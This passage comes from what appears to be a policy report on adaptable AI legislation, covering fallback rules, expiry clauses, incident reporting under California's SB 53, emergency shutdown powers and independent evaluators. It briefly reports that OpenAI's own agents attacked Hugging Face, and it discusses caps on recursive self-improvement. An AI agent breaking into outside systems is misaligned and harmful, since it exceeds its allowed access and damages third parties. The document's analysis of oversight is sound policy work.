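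A fallback reduces the danger that a law's detailed rules will not be ready in time. The AI Act required the EU's AI Office to arrange a code of practice for general-purpose models by May 2025. If the code was unfinished by that August, or was inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. The code came out in July, after the deadline but before the duties began. The Commission had a similar fallback for high-risk systems but did not use it in time, so a fallback alone is not enough.

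### Enabling powers, reviews and expiry dates

Enabling powers often have limits that reflect what legislators expected at the time. The AI Act lets the Commission add new uses to its list of high-risk AI, but only within the eight areas already on the list, such as education and policing, and only if the new uses pose at least as much risk as those already listed. Companion chatbots do not obviously fit any of the eight. A broader power would adapt better, but it would be easier to misuse and would make companies' duties harder to predict.

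California is considering a broad law that would depend less on forecasts. In November 2026 a state review recommended letting officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That month Representative Lori Trahan added self-improvement to the catastrophic risks in her federal bill, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The California power would let officials wait for evidence before imposing a cap. But AI already does part of the work of building its successors, so they would have to decide how much of that work to allow.

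Review clauses require someone to look at a law again. The AI Act, as adopted, required the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses needed changing. But a review usually produces only a report, which legislators can ignore.

An expiry clause is stronger because the law lapses unless someone renews it. The EU gave the Commission the power to change the compute threshold for a period of five years from August 2024, but that power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object. The Price-Anderson Act, which covered nuclear companies against the cost of accidents, was set to expire after ten years because Congress expected private insurers to take over once they had more experience. They never fully did, and by the first deadline the industry had come to depend on the act. Congress kept extending it, most recently in 2024 for 40 years.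 With an expiry date, legislators have to decide whether to renew a law, but the people who benefit from it will have had years to prepare for that decision.

### Reporting duties that produce evidence

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 mainly as a way of collecting evidence for later rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and the state checks what they say. Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which is important because dangerous behaviour can appear before release. From January 2027 the office must also publish a yearly summary of incident reports without naming the companies.

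Reporting duties depend less on forecasts than the other techniques do, but the law must still define what to report, and SB 53's definition did not clearly cover the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The November review recommended wider incident reporting. The state was able to correct the gap in the definition only because the companies had disclosed the incidents anyway, which suggests that the first version of a reporting law should define incidents broadly.

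### Who decides that a trigger has been met?

Under most of these techniques, the company is the first to know that it has crossed a threshold, and often the only one. It counts its own calculations, chooses many of the tests and decides how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability. Under SB 53 it also writes the thresholds. A company can influence the result without lying, by testing early, when the model is weaker, or by defining the threshold so that a borderline result falls below it.

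A capability threshold can still depend on forecasts. In November, Anthropic decided, based on expectations about future models, that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The decision was cautious, but it was a matter of judgement, and the company was free to decide the opposite.

A law that lets a government agency decide when to act depends on that agency's judgment instead. Anthropic's draft bill would in effect have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). With only one agency in charge, a president who considers the danger a hoax could keep it from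 ever using that power.

Independent evaluators are the usual alternative, but they need access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of its AI research done by AI. Officials would need that figure to enforce a cap on self-improvement. But so far this access is voluntary, and a company can withdraw it. A company can also redact what the evaluators find, as Anthropic did with METR's most informative evidence.

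Few people have the skills for this work, and they move between the companies and the bodies that might evaluate them. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves spread knowledge and don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, but they are a reason to have more than one evaluator and to let the state, rather than the company, choose them. California has begun to build such a system with two laws. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

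Publishing evaluators' findings also matters. The outside experts who doubted the Fermi reactor were independent, but the public had no right to read such reports until Congress required their publication. Under a similar rule for AI, evaluators could publish their conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the company disagrees, withholding only technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor.
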